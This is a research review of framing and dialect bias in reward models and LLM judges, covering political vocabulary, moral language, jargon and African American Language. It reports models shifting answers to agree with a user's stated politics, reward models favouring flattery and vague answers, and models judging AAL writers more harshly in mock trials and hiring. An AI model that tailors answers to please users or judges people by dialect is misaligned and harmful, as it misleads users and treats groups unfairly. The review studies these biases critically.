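The best experiment on framing vocabulary tests language models that answer questions rather than models that grade answers. For their POLI-SHIFT dataset, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote matched versions of political questions that differ only in contested terms, covering ten topics across the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested seven models with downloadable weights and three closed ones. Each model rated its agreement with statements on a five-point scale and wrote short answers that three LLM judges placed on the same scale.

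Changing the terms moved the models' answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses those terms. Every model's answers moved in this direction in both formats. Among the open-weight models, 16.9% of pairs produced answers on opposite sides of the issue, compared with 4.2% among the closed ones.

The closed-model average combines very different results. With the five-point scale, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-weight average of 24.0%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%. So the results don't show that closed models in general resist loaded terms. The terms had the largest effects on Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and the smallest on immigration (0.28).

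Some of the movement may be a reasonable response to content. One version of a question about Ukraine asks whether Britain should send military aid to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other refers to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Whether the invasion was unprovoked bears on whether Britain should help, so the two versions differ in content as well as labels. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues planned to keep the meaning constant, but because of such differences they describe their result only as sensitivity to politically loaded wording.

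In the short answers, a model may also repeat "the Kiev regime" from the question, and a judge may take the phrase as a sign of opposition to aid even if the rest of the answer is balanced. Some of the measured change in position would then be the judge's reaction to vocabulary. The judges did not know which version of the question a model had received, and their median rating agreed well with human ratings in a sample of 200 answers, but people may react to the phrase too. The share of open-weight models' short answers that switched sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. This problem doesn't affect the five-point ratings, where the terms generally had a larger effect.

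A model might follow the question's terms because it infers the user's politics from them and tries to agree. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also told the models directly whether the user was liberal or conservative, which lets us compare the effect of the question's wording with the effect of stating the user's politics. The table shows the movement in points for five of the models.

| Model | Contested terms, five-point scale | Contested terms, short answers | User said to be liberal rather than conservative |
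|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

If the terms worked only by revealing the user's politics, the models that adapted most to a stated ideology should also have reacted most to the terms. Qwen adapted the most but was among the least sensitive to the terms, while Command A showed roughly the reverse pattern. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but agreement with the user probably doesn't fully explain the terms' effect.

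POLI-SHIFT is some evidence that preference models react to political vocabulary, since developers build them from the same kinds of language models, but it doesn't predict which side they would favour. The language models it tested followed whichever terms the question used, so a preference model with the same habit might prefer answers that match the user's vocabulary and show no fixed preference for "undocumented" or "illegal". The result also may not carry over to grading answers, because a model can agree less with a position and still recognise a good argument for it.

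### Moral language

Political wording includes moral language as well as labels. Moral foundations theory, a psychological account of political disagreement, identifies five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to research summarised in *Polarization and Morality* (2024), liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives give similar weight to all five. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites a study in which support for immigration restrictions was associated with loyalty, authority and sanctity, and opposition with care and fairness.

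The closest test of reward models used single words with no political position attached. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had ten reward models score 2,040 words from a moral foundations dictionary as answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher.

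Neither pattern is clearly left or right, because each combines a concern that liberals stress with at least one that conservatives value more than liberals do. Some of the rankings may not reflect values. When the prompt was about the worst thing ever, the difference between Llama and Gemma reversed for care words, as one would expect if Gemma-based models value care more, but it stayed the same for authority, loyalty and sanctity words. A model that ranks loyalty words higher as answers to both questions may simply assign those words a higher probability.

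Models that grade longer moral arguments can also pass on a preferred register. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a language model on its own judgements of which of two arguments about a moral dilemma was better. Although the judge's ratings resembled those of human annotators, the trained model adopted the register that the judge rewarded. It became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but reframing a dilemma remained a problem. The study doesn't show that the register belongs to one political side.

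### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have had a preference model score the same position in both sides' vocabulary, or in both sides' moral language. The experiment would be fairly simple. Take the question "What should the government do about people who live here without legal permission?" and these four answers:

| | "Undocumented migrants" | "Illegal immigrants" |
|---|---|---|
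| **Let them stay** | Undocumented migrants who have worked here for years should get legal status, because they would then pay more tax. | Illegal immigrants who have worked here for years should get legal status, because they would then pay more tax. |
| **Make them leave** | Undocumented migrants should have to leave, even after years of work, because letting them stay would encourage others to come. | Illegal immigrants should have to leave, even after years of work, because letting them stay would encourage others to come. |

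Comparing scores along a row gives the effect of the label, and comparing them down a column gives the effect of the position together with its reason. Using several reasons for each position would stop one weak reason from looking like a political slant.

A full version might work as follows:

1. Choose about 200 questions across 20 or so topics, and write them in neutral terms. If the vocabulary effect is small by the usual convention (d = 0.2), about 200 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting it. Questions on the same topic are not fully independent, so more would be better.
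2. Write each answer with one side's terms, the other side's terms and a neutral alternative, such as "people without legal status". The neutral version shows whether a model rewards one label or penalises the other.
3. Ask people from both political sides whether the versions make the same claims, and how loaded they find each term. Report pairs that they dispute separately, because a gap there may reflect content.
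4. Add two controls: a nonpolitical change of wording, such as "car" to "automobile", and a factual error. These show whether a reaction to a political term is large compared with a reaction to any substitution or to a real mistake.
5. Have reward models score every answer. Ask LLM judges which argument is better, in both orders, and ask separately which one they agree with.
6. Repeat part of the test with each side's terms in the question, to see whether models prefer answers that match the user's vocabulary.

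Swapping a single term isolates its effect but leaves out much of what makes a text sound partisan, so a second set of answers should be rewritten in a different style throughout. The rewriting rules in *Polistemics* (2026), which evaluates language models as sources of political information, would be a useful start. They turn a party's explanation of its position into four to six sentences, put a bare statement of the position first, and forbid new policy arguments. They also preserve the party's original rhetoric, which this experiment would instead have to translate into the other side's.

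Moral language needs its own analysis because it usually changes the reason for a position. "Borders should be stricter out of respect for the law" and "Borders should be stricter out of fairness to those who waited" defend the same policy with different arguments. As with other emphasis frames, a grader could reasonably prefer one of them. But if a grader rewards an appeal to fairness when it supports the left's position and not when an equally good one supports the right's, that would suggest a political bias.

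*The Moral Debater* (2022) reports a similar experiment on people, in which liberals and conservatives ranked arguments that varied in position and moral framing. Some arguments stressed care and fairness, some stressed loyalty, authority and purity, and some had no controlled framing. Conservatives put a morally framed argument first 75% of the time and liberals 63%. If each ranking contained one argument of each type, chance would give 67%, so neither group's preference was strong. Researchers could give the same arguments to a preference model with little change and check whether the model's rankings resemble those of liberals, conservatives or neither.

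The results would give separate estimates of α, β and γ. A large α would mean that the model favours one side's positions and reasons, which a neutral vocabulary would not fix. If β were large, a conservative could raise an answer's score by using liberal terms, or a liberal could by using conservative ones. A large positive γ would mean that the model gives lower scores to answers that don't use their own side's vocabulary. TwinViews cannot measure that penalty, because γ cancels out when each side uses its own words.

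## Where the sensitivity comes from

A reward model can pick up a preference for certain wording from the human choices in its training data, or from the language model it started as. Evidence exists for both sources, but most of it concerns jargon, single words and notes about the author rather than dialect. Experiments that alter the internal activity of LLM judges also show how a cue in a text can affect the score, regardless of where the model learned to react to it.

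### Small imbalances in preference data

The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets. The researchers took 2,500 of its pairs and looked at those in which only one answer had a given feature. The answer with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of such pairs, and the answer formatted as a list in 65.5%. The lean towards jargon is slight. If 500 pairs differed in jargon, for example, it would be only about two standard errors from an even split.

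They then used their rewritten pairs to compare the reward models with people. Across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36 on average).

The human figure comes from the people who judged the rewritten pairs, not from the training data, so the contrast with the models doesn't directly measure how much training exaggerated patterns in the data. For vagueness, the correlation in the training data was about the same as among the human judges, so the models' stronger preference for vague answers wasn't simply copied from the data. The training data slightly favoured jargon, while the human judges clearly disfavoured it, so the models may have learned their tolerance of jargon fairly accurately from the data.

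Training can turn a small imbalance into a larger preference in two ways. The simpler one follows from the Bradley–Terry rule. If jargon-heavy answers win 54.4% of the time and jargon is the only thing a model can use to predict the choices, the model learns a reward gap of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Other differences between ordinary answers usually outweigh a gap that small. But if a rewrite removes those differences, the jargon-heavy answer scores higher every time, even though the model still predicts only a 54.4% chance that it will be chosen.

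Training can also give a feature credit for something that accompanies it. Suppose that the jargon-heavy answer is better informed in 74% of pairs. People choose it 70% of the time when it is better informed and 10% of the time when it is worse informed. Overall, it wins

0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.10 = 54.4% of the time.

These people dislike jargon. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, they would choose the answer with jargon only about 34% of the time if both answers were equally well informed. But a reward model that doesn't detect which answer is better informed will fit only the 54.4% rate at which they chose jargon, and learn to reward it. The numbers are invented, but this would explain how a dataset could favour jargon even though people reject it when it is the only difference between two answers.

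The results for list formatting show that an increase over the training data isn't always an error. The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of rewritten pairs, well above the 65.5% in the training data, but people preferred it about as often. When little else differs, a mild preference can decide more choices for people too.

### Who makes the choices

The people who supply preference data vary between datasets. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, whereas 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India contributed to the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). This larger group came through a data-labelling platform, and half completed 26 conversations or fewer. They had instructions to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. A contractor who follows a company's rubric may instead record the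 company's preferences about tone.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared what several datasets reward. The other datasets favoured polite answers, but votes from a public arena, where users compare two assistants, did not appear to. The arena votes also did little to encourage ethical caveats. A developer who changes the dataset could therefore unintentionally change how a reward model scores a courteous or cautious tone.

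How choices are collected may also matter. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, cites earlier work suggesting that side-by-side comparisons favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers. That could contribute to reward models' penalty for hedging. The paper recommends collecting ratings and other kinds of feedback alongside comparisons, and warns that a narrow or poorly documented choice of annotators can amplify bias.

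Mire and colleagues used their dialect classifier to look for African American Language (AAL) in the public datasets used to train the reward models they tested. They found little AAL, though they could examine only part of the data. Most of the datasets also lack detailed records of who the annotators were, with PRISM a notable exception.

No published study appears to have measured whether annotators choose an answer less often because it is in AAL. They might well, since the academics in Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' experiment tended to rate the same science lower when the English was less standard. But if preference datasets contain hardly any AAL, prejudiced choices between answers in AAL and answers in mainstream English can't be the main source of a penalty. The model would have to generalise from something else, such as choices against slang or spelling mistakes, or from what it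 learned before preference training.

### Scores for every word

One way to look for preferences that come from the base model is to have a reward model score words with no argument around them. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token (a word, word fragment or symbol) in their vocabularies as a candidate for the "greatest thing ever". All ten models started from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000.

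Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the Llama-based one put "freedom" and "opportunity" there. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the first model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the second.

Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference, but changing it to "worst" did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The models also tended to separate positive words more finely than negative ones when the question was positive. For the "worst" question, they separated negative words more finely on average, though only five of the ten models did so. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only for the better answer may leave reward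 models less able to distinguish between bad answers.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the pattern. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the base model, which learned how common each word is when it was trained to predict text.

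A preference for common words could disadvantage dialects that are rare in print, though Yang's scores for isolated AAL words showed no such penalty.

### Words that name groups

Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" was near the bottom for the Llama-based model above. Christian and colleagues searched for the short answers that its Gemma-based counterpart scored lowest, and found "Jews" among them for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question.

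They also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where 12,515 people had voted between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items on the website, but averaged around 6,600th across the reward models. The voters were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as names.

Christian and colleagues propose that group names often appear in the rejected answers of datasets meant to make assistants harmless, because hateful answers mention those groups. A reward model may learn to penalise the names themselves. The low scores for "Jews" on both questions fit this explanation better than a learned association between Jews and badness, which should have raised the score for "worst". The ranking of "Black people" is harder to interpret without comparable figures for other racial groups, since a reward model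 might score any racial group low as an answer to that question.

A low score for a group's name doesn't imply a low score for an author who belongs to the group. Kumar and colleagues' models, for instance, often gave a comment a higher score when it began "I am black".

### Freedom, love and the base model

The ten public models differed in size, developer and training data as well as in base model. On its own, the base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. But once Christian and colleagues controlled for each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the base model's contribution was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Isolating its effect required new reward models that differed only in base model.

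Christian and colleagues measured the difference more carefully before training such models for their 2026 study. They used a published list of words for agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends"). The ten public models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for questions about the worst thing. The effects were small to medium (d = 0.40 to 0.43).

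The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, even before any instruction tuning. To see whether it was among the largest differences between Llama and Gemma, the researchers treated the gap between the two as a reward. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, log q − log p measures how much a reward would have to favour that token to turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that this measure can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

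score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

Suppose "Love" has a probability of 0.6 under Gemma and 0.2 under Llama. The unweighted difference is −1.1 and the weighted score is −0.44. A junk token whose probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion has a larger unweighted difference, −6.9, but a weighted score of almost zero.

In a comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Love" was in the bottom two in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested.

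The training experiment compared two reward models, one built on Llama 3.2 3B and the other on Gemma 2 2B, trained with the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. During training on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the Llama-based model's scores rose for words such as "families", and the Gemma-based model's rose for words such as "choice". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

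Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data shrank the gap, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. That number may not hold for other models. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of language models from China, still differed from Llama-based and Gemma-based ones after 100,000 pairs. Two public models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their developers had used a training method meant to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

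These runs are the clearest evidence that a reward model inherits preferences that did not come from its training data. They don't show that it inherits preferences about wording, because "freedom" and "love" are different answers to the question. The nearest evidence about dialect comes from Yang, who found that Ai2's two smaller reward models, which had different starting points, leaned towards opposite dialects.

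### Why one word tells us little about an argument

A one-word answer has no grammar, no reasons and almost no register. "Illegal" would be a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, but we can infer almost nothing from its score there about how a model would treat the phrase "illegal immigrants" in an argument about border policy. Reward models are also trained on few one-word answers, so these scores depend heavily on how the models generalise.

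Small additions can change a score more than the choice of word does. When Christian and colleagues' Gemma-based model scored answers to what the greatest thing ever is, "LOVE" got 4.6 and "miracle" got 3.9. Putting "LOVE" in asterisks, which many chat programs display as bold type, raised its score to 9.0, a far larger difference than the 0.7 points between the two words.

Christian and colleagues also used an automated search to find longer answers with very high or low scores, since testing every possible sentence would take far too long. Some patterns from the single words reappeared, including high scores for love and low scores for code. But many of the winning answers were ungrammatical strings, and they did not formally test framing effects on longer text. Word scores are useful for finding possible biases and comparing base models, but they can't replace scores for complete arguments,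 each written in two wordings.

In Yang's study, for example, isolated AAL words scored high, but half of the reward models favoured mainstream English on full problems.

### Text that models find harder to predict

Yang also looked for differences between dialects in the base models, before any preference training. The texts were again the ReDial problems, whose AAL versions come from the 13 speakers described in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). For each problem, one speaker rewrote it and another checked that it sounded natural.

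Yang measured the loss of nine base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on the problems in both dialects. Loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. Every model had a higher loss on AAL, by 0.56 on average. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the models typically gave the actual next token about 1.75 times as much probability in a mainstream problem as in an AAL one.

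ReDial is based on popular reasoning benchmarks, so part of this gap may arise because the models were trained on the original wording but not on the new AAL versions. Testing the models on new mainstream paraphrases by the same writers would show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

Yang then compared gradients. A gradient is the set of changes to a model's weights that would reduce its loss on a text, so training on two texts with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways. The table gives the average similarity between the gradient of a mainstream problem and that of another text, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

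| Text compared with a mainstream problem | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated mainstream problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| **The same problem in AAL** | **0.35** |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |

The original version of a problem was more similar to a different mainstream problem than to its own AAL version. The similarity between the two versions was nearly the same whether or not the model could solve both, so difficulty doesn't explain the result.

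Yang concludes that dialect can disturb the training signal more than a change of content does. That is true of this measure, but it is biased towards differences in form. A base model learns to predict the next token, and predicting "be" after "he" in AAL requires different knowledge from predicting "is", so someone who wanted a model to write both dialects well would expect their gradients to differ somewhat. The unrelated problems also came from the same benchmark and shared its style.

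Rare spellings don't seem to fully explain why models have difficulty with AAL. Tokenizers often split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens, so "buildin'" may take three tokens where "building" takes one. But when Yang had models process both dialects one character at a time, the accuracy gap between dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four.

Unfamiliarity could plausibly lower a reward, since Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that LLM judges prefer predictable answers. If this were the main influence, though, all of Yang's reward models would probably lean towards mainstream English, and three leaned significantly the other way. Yang varied only the question, so an unfamiliar answer might still lower scores more consistently. Yang also trained no models, so the study can't establish when a difference between dialects arises or whether a difference in the base model causes one in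 the rewards.

### From cue to score inside a judge

Xu and colleagues studied the internals of LLM judges to find out how irrelevant cues change a score. They took answers to 4,500 benchmark questions and made favourable and unfavourable versions using seven kinds of cue, including tone, length, citations, and notes about the author or earlier reviewers. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score in all seven judges, with drops ranging from 0.36 points out of 10 for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues had much less effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points, while an emotional, hostile tone lowered it by only 0.07.

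To check that these cues were irrelevant, graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals and rated their quality as almost exactly equal. But the students saw both versions together and could tell that an added note had left the answer unchanged, whereas the judge saw one version at a time. A person who saw only the version with bad reviews might also have marked it down.

The researchers then recorded the judge's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents what the model has computed so far, just before it gave a score. At a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the unaltered answers formed a tight cluster and most altered answers were far from it. Favourable and unfavourable cues both moved answers out of the cluster, and an answer's position did not correspond to its score. So the distance from the cluster seems to reflect whether a cue is present rather than how it affects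 the score.

To isolate the effect on the score, they took cases in which an unfavourable cue had cost at least two points, and estimated the typical change in hidden state. This gave a direction v for each kind of cue. They could then add it to the hidden state h of an unaltered answer,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and let the model finish scoring. If v matters to the score, adding it should make the judge behave as if the cue were there, and subtracting it from an altered answer should undo the cue's effect.

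Both worked. The table shows how many points the judge's scores moved when the researchers added a direction to unaltered answers. As controls, they used directions from other cues and random directions of the same strength.

| Cue | Its own direction | Directions from other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| "Extremist" author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
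| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had little effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Directions from other cues had a moderate effect, which suggests that the cues share a component and that each also has its own. The shared component might be little more than a tendency towards low scores, since every direction came from cases where the score had dropped.

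Subtracting the direction had a less complete effect, removing between 52% and 62% of the shift in scores for three of the cues. Xu and colleagues also tuned α for the largest effect that kept the output valid and didn't scramble the order of the scores too much, so the added change may be stronger than any that a real cue produces. They conclude that these directions are sufficient to change scores, but leave open whether the judge normally relies on them.

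The directions also helped predict which unfavourable cues would lower a score. Given a random case with a lowered score and a random case without one, a predictor that used the directions ranked the first as more likely to be lowered 82% of the time on three benchmarks not used in its training, compared with 63% for an LLM given only the text.

None of the seven cues was a dialect, but a judge would have the information needed to react to one. Yang trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of nine language models as they answered ReDial problems, and it identified the dialect of the problem at least 99% of the time. However, a model can represent a dialect without its scores depending on it, and may need to represent it to understand the text. Applying Xu and colleagues' method to the difference between AAL and mainstream versions of the same answer would test whether the dialect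 information changes the reward.

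## Whether the bias reaches the finished model

A reward model's bias toward certain wording affects users only if training passes it on to the assistant. In theory, even a small reward gap can greatly change how often an assistant uses a given wording, but the evidence from real models is weaker. Many language models still rate writers of African American Language (AAL) harshly after preference training, but much of that prejudice seems to come from earlier stages of training. In one direct comparison, a reward model's bias did not carry over to the assistant trained with it.

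### From a reward gap to a habit

Reinforcement learning from a reward model balances high rewards against staying close to the starting model. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result in their 2026 study. The trained model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x would be

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where π_base is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means that training puts more weight on reward. (The formula for DPO's implicit reward uses the same letter for the inverse of this quantity.)

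Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × reward gap).

Suppose a formal version of an answer scores 0.4 higher than a casual one, and β is 5. Training then multiplies the odds of the formal version by exp(2), or about 7.4. An assistant that initially used the two equally often would then use the formal one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.4 means people would prefer the formal version in only 60% of comparisons, so training can greatly amplify a mild preference.

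Real training only approximates this formula. The algorithm learns from answers the assistant produces, so a wording that never comes up gets no score. Engineers may stop training before the assistant reaches the ideal balance, and what it learns on one set of prompts can spread unpredictably to others.

Training can only reward or penalise wordings that the assistant produces. Most assistants already reply in mainstream English, so a reward model that penalises AAL has few AAL answers to act on. The steering towards mainstream English that Mire and colleagues measured might therefore change little. A preference for formal over casual English could have more influence, since it applies to almost every answer.

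### Did the assistant learn the reward model's opinions?

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared a reward model with the assistant trained on its scores. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag, and had the Starling 7B reward model score 181 countries as answers. On average, it rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. Its ranking of 21 countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views of them in a 2017 Gallup poll.

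Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by the probability the Starling assistant assigned to each answer. This ranking had little in common with the reward model's and was much closer to those from Mistral, the assistant's base model, and from other assistants built on Mistral. They suggest that the reward model had no influence here because such questions don't come up in preference training. Even if that is right, an assistant could still pick up a bias about register, because every training answer has a register.

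Preference training can also introduce a bias, depending on its data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open model. The preference hardly changed during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but rose sharply during preference training with DPO. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without acquiring it. In the DPO stage, the Instruct model was trained on comparisons between chat answers, and the Think model on comparisons between a strong model's reasoning and a weak model's.

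### What human feedback did to dialect prejudice

Most research on dialect in finished models builds on Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise technique to text by putting a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measuring the probability of various adjectives as the next word. For pairs of tweets with the same meaning, an adjective's association with AAL is

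q = average of log [P(adjective | AAL version) / P(adjective | mainstream version)].

A positive q means the model links the adjective more strongly with AAL. Across 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives most associated with AAL were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in surveys that began in 1933. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" ranked near the top in both the 1933 survey and three of the older model families. Yet when prompts named Black people instead of quoting AAL, most models' associations were more positive than those in any of the surveys. Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with dialect covert prejudice and those with a named race overt prejudice.

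They also had the models make decisions about the writers. The models tended to link AAL with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and mainstream English with jobs such as professor or economist. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAL writers and 62.1% of mainstream English writers. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of AAL writers and 22.8% of mainstream English writers. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the researchers compared the probabilities of two set outcomes, so these figures show a bias in the models' associations but are a poor guide to how a real legal tool would behave. Further tests with Appalachian English and noisy text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the results.

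Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. The table gives the average favourability of each model's five strongest associations, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the racial group (overt) | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Text in AAL (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

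The overt improvement was statistically significant, but the covert one was not. A separate measure of the strength of the old stereotypes in the models rose slightly for AAL, but this could easily be chance. According to the paper's abstract, human feedback widens the gap between covert and overt stereotypes. This is because overt statements improved, not because covert prejudice clearly got worse.

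This finding depends on one pair of models. OpenAI's method also included supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the reward model's effect. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, addressed this by training Llama 3 8B themselves and running the same tests before and after. They trained it on Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless answers, using three methods. RLOO uses a separate reward model, while DPO and ORPO learn directly from human choices.

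None of the three changed the covert pattern much. The pattern was more complex than the one Hofmann and colleagues had found. Both before and after training, Llama 3 associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAL, and neutral traits with mainstream English. Mistral's pattern was different from the start and changed little with DPO. Longer training and other preference data made little difference, and the broad pattern remained even when Barnhart and colleagues used 74,806 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAL.

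The order of training mattered more. DPO on the base model shifted its associations between traits and dialect by 0.175 on average, but by only 0.053 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Since developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first, preference training may have even less effect on these associations in commercial models.

The training may have been too weak to show what a developer's full process does. Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and scores from two reward models sometimes conflicted on whether a trained model had improved. Meta's own Instruct version of Llama 3, which had much more training, had a different covert pattern. It treated favourable and unfavourable traits more alike, but linked most traits of both kinds with mainstream English.

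### Newer models

The contrast between dialect and more visible signs of race also appears in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about the writers of short texts and the people described in them. On average, the models called a writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when a self-introduction was in AAL. They called the person in a short biography hireable 3.1 points more often when the name was Black instead of white. All 19 models had both tendencies. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for names because auditors often test for name bias, and have paid less attention to dialect. This is plausible, but the study didn't test the models before and after training.

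The size of the dialect gap is also uncertain. It comes from 15 pairs of introductions, and the AAL versions contained features from a standard list, such as "ain't" and "gon'". There was no third version in casual mainstream English, so some of the gap could be a reaction to informality. Informality would help explain why the models called the AAL versions' tone professional 77 points less often, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they called the writers intelligent 18 points less often.

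In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open-weight models and found much smaller effects. The models completed descriptions of possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAL than after mainstream English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English, a more formal variety. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Nigerian speaker, so hostility to Nigerians can't be the whole explanation. However, a language model wrote both sets of Nigerian texts, and the formal ones may simply have been tidier than the tweets they came from.

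As a control, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect texts with statements that a person liked red or blue. These statements also changed the scores, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. After AAL, the models also assigned higher probabilities to both words in some pairs of opposites, such as "dirty" and "clean" as descriptions of a roommate. Like Llama 3's link between AAL and both extremes, this means a more probable insult doesn't always indicate a worse opinion.

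Naming a dialect may not have the same effect as naming a race. When Kondapally and colleagues told models which of two tweets was in AAL, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated the tweets further apart than they had without labels. So training a model to speak well of Black people may not make it speak well of AAL, even when a prompt identifies the dialect.

### Who gets better service

An assistant can also disadvantage speakers of a dialect by understanding them less well. Ryan and colleagues tested this with transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The models had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Base models were right about 5% to 8% of the time for every group. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral raised accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians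 and 15.2 for Indians.

Accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points across the models tested. Preference training changed accuracy much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The base models were so inaccurate that they could hardly have had a large gap, so some of the later difference may have been latent in them. The groups also played separate games, so their conversations differed in more than dialect.

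The models' viewpoints narrowed in a similar way. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, but this reversed in every finished assistant. Agreement also shifted towards Americans relative to people in China and Jordan, but not clearly relative to Germans or Australians. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that instruction tuning made multilingual models more likely to give answers that assume a US setting, even in languages other than English. The tuning also tended to make the models represent different regions more evenly, so the narrowing wasn't uniform.

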